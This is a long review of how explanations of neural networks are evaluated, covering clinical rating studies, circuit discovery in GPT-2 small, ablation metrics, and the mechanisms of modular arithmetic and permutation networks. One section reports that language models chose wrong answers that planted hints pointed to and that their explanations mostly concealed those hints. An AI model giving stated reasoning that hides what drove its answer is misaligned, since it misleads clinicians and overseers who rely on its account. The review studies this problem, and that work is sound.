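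Havaldar and colleagues call what they measure expert alignment and treat faithfulness as a separate quality. The second step keeps only claims that explain the prediction, but it doesn't test faithfulness, because the judge sees only the input, the prediction and the explanation. If a model detected sepsis from the hour at which a nurse ordered a blood test, an explanation citing that hour would be faithful but would score 0, just as the word "Netflix" scored 0 against the phrase that a person had marked.

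### Ratings compared with tests of the model

Two studies from 2026 collected specialists' ratings and also tested the models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the team added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74%, 80% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. The team also deleted, one at a time, the parts of each question that the models' stated reasoning steps relied on. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, although some may have had no effect because the rest of the question contained the same information.

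Five physicians then rated the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum, without knowing which model had written which answer. They gave ChatGPT the highest scores for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and the lowest for potential harm, even though it had almost never disclosed the hints. The physicians rated different answers from the ones in the hint test, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Ten laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but none of the rating scales concerned how the model had reached its answer.

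Yeo and colleagues explicitly asked four hospital clinicians about faithfulness. The clinicians compared 50 pairs of explanations, each with one based on the team's method and one based on integrated gradients. A language model wrote both explanations from the methods' outputs. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the new method for its clinical reasoning and how easily they could act on it, but the vote on faithfulness was nearly tied. Yet the new method scored better on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, for four of the five types of model, in one case by 0.097 to 0.049. Either the clinicians couldn't see a real difference, or the prose had hidden it. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source. When they removed the clinical labels from their method's output, its explanations no longer clearly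 beat those based on integrated gradients.

A specialist's knowledge can even make an unfaithful explanation harder to spot. In one exam question described in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answers, but the model's explanations rarely mentioned it. A physician might find nothing wrong with an explanation that cites other relevant symptoms, especially if the answer is right. But *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) finds that, across 150 medical exam questions, explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore argues that rubrics should score faithfulness separately from correctness and completeness.

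Including explanations of known origin can show what raters are responding to. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), a radiologist and two trainees rated the usefulness of heat maps on 160 chest X-rays. Ten of the maps were random noise and ten were artificial maps based on outlines of the collapsed lung, so neither kind came from the model's computation. If raters score the noise as highly as the model's maps, they aren't distinguishing between the two. If they prefer the artificial maps to the model's, they are rewarding medical accuracy.

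### Predicting what the model will do

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps people predict a model's answers to changed versions of an input. Suppose a model predicts sepsis and cites the patient's high temperature. Researchers write altered versions of the record, for instance with a normal temperature or an older patient. A physician reads the explanation and predicts the model's answer for each version, and the researchers then run the model on them. Yuan and colleagues describe two measures. Simulation precision is how well the person's predictions match the model's answers, so eight correct predictions out of ten give 0.8. Simulation generality is how varied the altered inputs are, which matters because ten records that differ only in the patient's name would reveal little about the explanation.

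In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced these measures and found that explanations from GPT-4 and other language models had low precision. Precision also didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so plausibility was a poor guide to whether an explanation would help people predict the model.

Specialists can often predict a good model's answers without reading its explanations, which complicates this test. If the model is correct on 90% of the altered records, a physician who ignores the explanation and gives the correct answer each time will have a precision of 0.9. The test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, and enough records on which the model is wrong. A physician may also predict poorly because they misunderstood a faithful explanation. Even a large improvement over the comparison group shows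 only that the explanation captures the model's behaviour on those records.

The most useful prediction may be that a model will fail because it relies on a spurious cue. The snow in the LIME experiment was easy to see and recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on cues planted in the data, then examined whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't already know about it. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input also indicated that a model relied on a spurious cue when it did not.

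A specialist who notices a suspicious highlight has a hypothesis that researchers can test by altering the highlighted cue and running the model again. Researchers can test explanations in words the same way. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a protocol that compares a model's account of how much it depends on one type of input, such as images, with its behaviour when researchers remove or restore that input.

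## Can circuits found by researchers serve as the reference?

A published circuit is based on patching experiments on the model itself, unlike specialists' markings, so other researchers have used such circuits as answer keys for automatic search methods. The most studied example concerns how GPT-2 small predicts which of two names comes next. This model is a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

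### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

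A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this procedure. They worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching, which replaces only the signal that one head sends to chosen later components. The replacement came from a sentence with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that directly changed the final logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

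| Group | Number of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first and record where the first one stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by another route, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
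| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" to the output if the name movers stop working |

The team also tested the roles of individual heads. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

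Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding duplicated names, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

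### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, the team ablated every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its activations with averages from sentences with three different names. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLP layers in place for this test. When they ablated all of these layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on components whose role it doesn't explain.

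A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate sets of heads, either of which can do the whole job, and researchers find only one. Their circuit is faithful, but if they knock out that set in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. The completeness test looks for such differences. Let F be the average logit difference and K any set of heads from the circuit:

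incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

The score should be small for every choice of K. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the score as large as possible, and reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Removing the same heads therefore affected the circuit and the model very differently. The highest-scoring sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not interpret them.

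Minimality requires that every head in the circuit contribute something. The team tested each head by removing it after removing a chosen set of others, because some heads matter only when others are missing. For instance, knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. Every head passed, but the test required a change of only 1% of the original logit difference.

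Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads in some other groups. The simpler circuit was about as faithful. Removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete, but the head-by-head search found similarly large failures in both circuits. The team reported that their own circuit had failed the hardest tests and that gaps in their understanding remained. Later researchers nevertheless used that circuit as a reference for the correct answer.

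### Using published circuits to grade ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of this work, the repeated patching. Their algorithm, ACDC, removes edges from the full network one at a time:

1. Choose prompts for the task, corrupted versions of them, and a threshold τ. Start with every edge in the circuit.
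2. Begin at the output and work back through the components towards the input.
3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace its signal with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much further this moves the circuit's output probabilities from the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
5. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
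6. Repeat for every remaining edge.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. ACDC removes an edge if doing so would raise the divergence to 0.22, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.30. A higher threshold therefore gives a smaller circuit.

To grade the result, Conmy and colleagues compared it edge by edge with a published circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the published circuit's edges that the method selected, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it selected. Running the method at many thresholds gives a curve of one rate against the other. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the published circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

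The best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Another team had already mapped a circuit for this task by hand, and its 262 edges served as the reference. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the reference, whereas a random selection of 68 would have included fewer than one reference edge on average. ACDC's selection covered all five of the circuit's component types but only 26% of its edges.

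That result came from one threshold and one way of measuring the output, the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Across all thresholds, ACDC's AUROC was 0.461 with this measure and 0.853 with KL divergence. (The calculation assumes the worst possible results between the thresholds tested, so a score can fall below 0.5.) On the indirect object task, the choice of measure also changed which method scored higher. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.869 and a gradient-based method called HISP scored 0.789. With the logit difference, ACDC scored 0.589 and HISP scored 0.836.

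### Errors in the answer key

Suppose researchers list 20 edges of a circuit and overlook five others that the model really uses. A search method that finds all 25 is marked as having five false positives, while a method that finds only the 20 listed edges gets a perfect score. Conmy and colleagues warned that their reference circuits probably had such gaps and also included edges that didn't belong.

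Conmy and colleagues found both kinds of error in a published circuit for Python docstrings, the notes that describe what a function does. The circuit comes from a small model that predicts which of the function's arguments a docstring will describe next. Its discoverers had evaluated a version with eight attention heads. ACDC found another head, which the discoverers later added because it improved performance. That head would have counted as a mistake if the eight-head version had been the reference. Two of the eight heads turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, so a method that correctly left them out would have scored lower. Conmy and colleagues removed those two from their reference.

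The indirect object task is a less clear case. At a high threshold, ACDC found nine heads, all of which Wang and colleagues had listed. At a much lower threshold, it also found the negative name movers and several heads that weren't on the list. Conmy and colleagues called these unlisted heads extraneous. They may be right, but comparing the heads with the list can't establish that, because the list had already failed its own completeness test.

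Even the edges of the reference were partly reconstructed. Wang and colleagues had described connections between groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the groups it connected to, and added the MLP layers. This produced 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. In the Greater-Than circuit, connections from earlier layers into certain heads would have made up more than half of the edges, so the team compromised by keeping only those from the early MLP layers.

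### Overlap without faithfulness

A circuit can also match the published one closely and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) studied edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made indirect object circuit. Its faithfulness score was 0%, so it did no better than the fully ablated model. The corresponding circuit for the Greater-Than task scored 51%.

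One missing connection can cause such a failure. On a subject-verb agreement task, the team compared EAP with an improved version that averages gradients over several blends of the normal and corrupted inputs. The reference was a circuit found by actual patching. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit began to overlap with the reference more than the improved method's circuit did, yet it was far less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the EAP circuit was less faithful because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. An overlap score counts that edge the same as any other, even though the circuit can hardly function without it.

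They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Over all pairs of tasks, overlap in components correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common failed and nearly identical ones succeeded. For pairs between these extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and the circuit for matching a capital to its country had an intersection over union of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored 0.20 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this difference.

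These results count against using overlap as a substitute for measuring faithfulness, but reference circuits can still be useful. A faithful circuit may leave out heads that work against the right answer, as the simpler indirect object circuit did. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap could instead measure completeness, if the hand-made circuit were complete.

### The effect of ablation choices

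The 87% score for the indirect object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had specified edges but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified word positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median score was well above 100%. Scores fell when they ablated every position, or when they used activations from a single sentence instead of averages as the replacement values.

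A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which also gave the lower score for their circuit. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while being far off on many prompts.

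The choice of ablation can change which edges belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny network compiled from a program, so its workings were already known. At each position in a list, the network calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input preserves that information, so the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros destroys it, so the edge seems essential. Conmy and colleagues had used the edges that matter under zero ablation as their reference, but in their main tests the search methods swapped activations between inputs. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference to the ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

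The indirect object task has the same ambiguity. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences preserves that signal and removes only the information about which name. Both choices are valid, but they define different circuits. A published circuit can therefore serve as a reference only for methods that use the same kind of ablation, or for edges that matter under both kinds.

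### The heads that lower the right answer

Researchers can identify the right heads and still describe their function too narrowly. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers helped the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it was wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that its main function is more general. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, whether or not it is a name, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit.

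After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect object sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the head suppresses it too, even though it is the right answer. Across ordinary text, the suppression improves the model's predictions overall.

To measure how much of the head this explains, the team removed everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from ablating the head's direct contribution altogether:

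effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head ablated)

The description explained 76.9% of the effect. For example, divergences of 0.023 and 0.100 would give 77%. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but they tested their account on general text, whereas the original label came from one type of sentence.

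Copy suppression also helps to explain why the model still performs well without its name mover heads. When researchers ablate those heads, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they stop making "Mary" less likely. This accounts for 39% of the compensation in later components.

None of this changes the list of heads or edges, so a method graded on edges would get the same score whether its users believed the old description or the new one. Grading descriptions against the published labels has a different weakness, because the labels are widely available. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 naming several of the circuit's groups and their roles, so an AI system that reproduces the labels may have remembered them.

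### Does the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small answers nearly all of the indirect object sentences correctly, so its mistakes have little effect on an average score. If the model wrongly answers "John" and a circuit answers "Mary", the circuit is correct but doesn't explain the model's behavior. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (September 2026) therefore measured separately how often circuits give the model's answer when the model is right and when it is wrong.

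The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. In a test using average activations, the hand-made circuit matched about 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. The circuit's faithfulness score in that test was 0.956. Circuits from three automatic methods, including ACDC, reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though those methods are designed to match the model's output rather than the right answer.

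Mistakes are often close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, so the team compared errors with right answers on which the model had been equally undecided. The hand-made circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors. The gap depended on the ablation, as the results from Miller and colleagues would suggest. When the ablation used activations from single sentences, the circuit reproduced 91.2% of the right answers and 40.6% of the errors. Not every circuit had such a gap. One automatically found circuit for the docstring task reproduced 65.6% of the right answers and 69.4% of the errors.

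Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the indirect object circuit had left out. They added 63 pairs of a head and a word position, chosen because they helped reproduce errors on the training sentences. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Simply biasing the circuit towards the subject's name, with the same drop in agreement on right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

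Some of the omitted heads carry information about the object being given. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model predicts "Courtney". The team took the 137 errors that the additions had newly reproduced and replaced the information at the object's position with that for "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of them. When the team repeated the test while holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect how well these heads steer the model away from the subject, but the team could not identify which property of the object matters.

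The larger circuit is also an incomplete reference. It still missed about a quarter of the errors, and in a further check on 5,200 sentences, its agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the team had set. But the additions show that the original circuit lacked parts that affect the model's answers. Scoring a search method against the original list of heads and positions would penalize it for finding those parts.

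## Does knowing how to solve a problem tell us how a network solves it?

If knowing how to do a task can ever serve as a reference for how a network does it, it should do so for arithmetic. Mathematicians know exactly what makes an answer right, whereas nobody has a complete theory of the sentences that GPT-2 small completes. A very small network can also learn arithmetic, so researchers can examine every weight and run the network on every possible input.

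### Two meanings of ground truth

Researchers often call the correct explanation the ground truth, but the phrase has two meanings. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer from the features that a model uses to reach its own answer. Suppose researchers draw artificial birds whose species depends only on the beak, but each type of beak always appears with the same type of wings. A model could learn to recognise the species from the wings. A faithful explanation of such a model should highlight the wings, even though the beak determines the species.

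To measure what the model uses, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part of the input at a time and calculate how much the model's confidence drops, the same subtraction used in comprehensiveness. If the model is 95% confident with the whole bird, 90% without the beak and 30% without the wings, the beak has an importance of 0.05 and the wings 0.65. They use artificial data because removing something from a real photograph means filling the gap with invented pixels, which could affect the model in other ways.

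This reference shows which parts of the input matter to the model, but not what the model does with them. Any method of adding two numbers needs both, so removing one doesn't reveal which method a network uses. Asking a language model how it adds might not help either, since it might describe the carrying taught in school but add in some other way. To find out which method it uses, researchers have to look at the computation itself.

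### Adding numbers as angles

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With a modulus of 13, the numbers run from 0 to 12, and 10 + 4 gives 1, because 14 is one more than 13.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with a modulus of 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs, and only after about 10,000 passes through them did it answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking. The team concluded that the trained network adds in four steps:

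1. Place each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum, w(a+b).
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
4. Add up these scores for several frequencies.

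The last step makes the right answer stand out. For example, with a modulus of 13, the right answer to 10 + 4 is 1. At frequency 1, it scores 1.00, and its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.89 each. Adding the scores for frequency 2 gives 2.00 for the right answer and 1.45 for each neighbour, so the lead grows from 0.11 to 0.55.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with evidence from each stage of the network. The embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the inputs) had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later stages made significant use of five of these. The weights that turn the MLP's activity into logits had ten main directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the MLP's activity along these directions. A weighted sum of the scores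 in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

They also replaced parts of the network with their mathematical descriptions. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Substituting the formulas for these neurons raised the network's loss (a measure of its error) by only 3% and didn't affect its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss a lot, but keeping only those frequencies reduced it by 70%.

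This is much stronger evidence than knowing that the method would work. The ablations show that the network depends on these frequencies, and the measurements show that its activity contains the sum of the angles. The second step is the least certain because it requires multiplying sines and cosines, and it isn't obvious how the MLP's neurons would do that. They use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

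### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network can add without this multiplication. They named the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. In an ordinary transformer, attention can multiply information from the two numbers. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight every position equally, the trained network used a method they called the Pizza.

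The Pizza method places the numbers on the same circle but takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for this, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The line lies at half the angle of the sum, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles it. The resulting score for each frequency is

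|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. For 10 and 4 with a modulus of 13, they are almost opposite each other at frequency 1, and the factor is about 0.12. The network would have little to go on if it used only this circle. At frequency 2 the numbers are next to each other, and the factor is about 0.97. These are the total scores over the two frequencies:

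| Method | Right answer, 1 | Answers 0 and 2 | Answers 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2.00 | 1.45 | −0.09 |
| Pizza | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Both methods give the right answer, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, but their closest wrong answers differ. The Clock's are 0 and 2, while the Pizza's are 7 and 8, which are the right answer's neighbours on the circle for frequency 2.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart in networks with a modulus of 59. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza method adds the embeddings, so the responses should be the same. The Clock method multiplies parts of them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

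The other measurement tests for the extra factor. It uses the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

distance irrelevance = average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a−b / its spread among all pairs

Suppose the right answer's score is always 10 when the numbers differ by 1 and always 2 when they differ by 6. The scores vary overall but not within either group, so the distance irrelevance is 0, as expected with the Pizza method. A value near 1 means the difference hardly affects the score, as in the Clock method.

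The team also replaced the embeddings with simplified versions that kept only the three main circles. This did more damage to the network with fixed attention, as expected if that network uses the Pizza method, because some pairs have small factors on all three circles.

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
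| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first of these results is the least surprising, because a network with fixed attention can do little except add the embeddings. Comparing the formulas directly is more informative. When the team kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who had tested only that formula might have taken it for a fairly good, if incomplete, explanation.

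Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Those with more attention tended towards the Clock and those with less towards the Pizza, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more attention to switch to the Clock. Some networks may have combined the two methods by using different ones on different circles. Many didn't fit either account. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% met the team's strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

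### Are the two methods really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They examined all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, instead of one by one, using the total input to each neuron before ReLU. If ordinary attention had already added the angles, every pair with the same sum should produce the same point on a circle. For example, 10 + 4 and 0 + 1 both equal 1 modulo 13, so their points should coincide. If the network had only added the embeddings, the points should fill a disc, with 10 + 4 near the centre at frequency 1 and 0 + 1 near the edge.

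Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the disc in it. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group's inputs, as they did in the Pizza network. The team then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With either kind of attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the Pizza. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

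They also found that neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention, though the two groups still differed considerably in average gradient symmetricity. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum a+b, as the Clock method requires. The team's proof that the Clock can't occur relies on a simplified formula for the neurons and assumes that they treat the two inputs alike. The evidence for a shared disc is strong, but it concerns the first layer of neurons and doesn't show that the networks are the same in every other respect.

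### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. A set with an operation like this is called a group if every step can be undone and one element changes nothing. Modular addition also forms a group, but the order of two rearrangements usually matters, while the order of two numbers being added does not. Researchers trained small networks to multiply two rearrangements, which means naming the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

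Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the idea of adding angles. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group as a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the elements. Rotations of a circle are a simple example. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c:

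score(c) = trace(ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is right, the last matrix exactly undoes the first two, which gives the highest possible trace.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort rearrangements into cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move card 1 to position 5". If the first rearrangement moves card 1 to position 2, the combined rearrangement belongs to this set only if the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5. A neuron can check for this match by adding two numbers. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it moves card 1. The second contributes the opposite of the number for whichever position it moves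 to position 5. When both positions are 2, the contributions are 2 and −2, which cancel. If the second rearrangement instead moved the card in position 4 to position 5, it would contribute 2, and the total would be 4.

A total other than zero rules out every rearrangement that moves card 1 to position 5. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs other neurons to detect those. Enough checks like this for different cards and positions leave only one possible rearrangement.

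Stander and colleagues found this sorting in more than 99% of neurons across 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six items. When they removed the neurons that didn't show it from the 128 five-item networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of those networks. They also tested clear predictions of the coset account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which detects negative totals as well as positive ones, made the loss much smaller.

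They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also explained why the logits resembled the trace formula. The number of cosets two rearrangements share correlates with the trace, so a network that only checks cosets would seem to follow the formula.

### What each account left out

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron uses a single representation, meaning one family of matrices, but they hadn't explained how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets, but many different sets of weights would match their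 description, including some that would perform badly. They also hadn't explained what the network's bias terms (constants added to the logits) do.

Wu and colleagues explained both observations by finding that the weights contain a small set of vectors, or directions in space, that the matrices rearrange among themselves. In one four-dimensional representation of the five-card rearrangements, the set has five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix reorders them in the same way that its rearrangement reorders the cards. Any neuron weights with both earlier properties must come from such a set. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, and together these neurons favour the right answer.

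This also explained why networks learn another four-dimensional representation of the five-card group much less often, a result that had puzzled researchers. That representation's smallest set has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Testing explanations with proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network must be. Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs of five-card rearrangements, but this requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee the accuracy with less computation. Their program works as follows:

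1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a minimum for the right answer's lead over every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much that lead could differ in the real network.
4. Count the pair as proved if the minimum lead is larger than the maximum difference.

If the idealised network's lead is at least 6 and the real network can differ by at most 4, the real network must be right. If the real network could differ by 7, the program can't prove it right on that pair, even though it may well be. The share of proved pairs is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A false explanation can't raise this share above the true accuracy, because the program checks the explanation against the actual weights.

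The team trained 100 networks on the five-card group. Using the explanation based on sets of vectors, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. Proofs based on this explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. They were faster because the idealised network treats all pairs symmetrically, so a single run is enough to check it. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% accuracy for every network, and the team couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

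For about half of the networks, the new explanation also gave no guarantee. The team examined these failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so the failed proofs exposed a gap that those observations had not.

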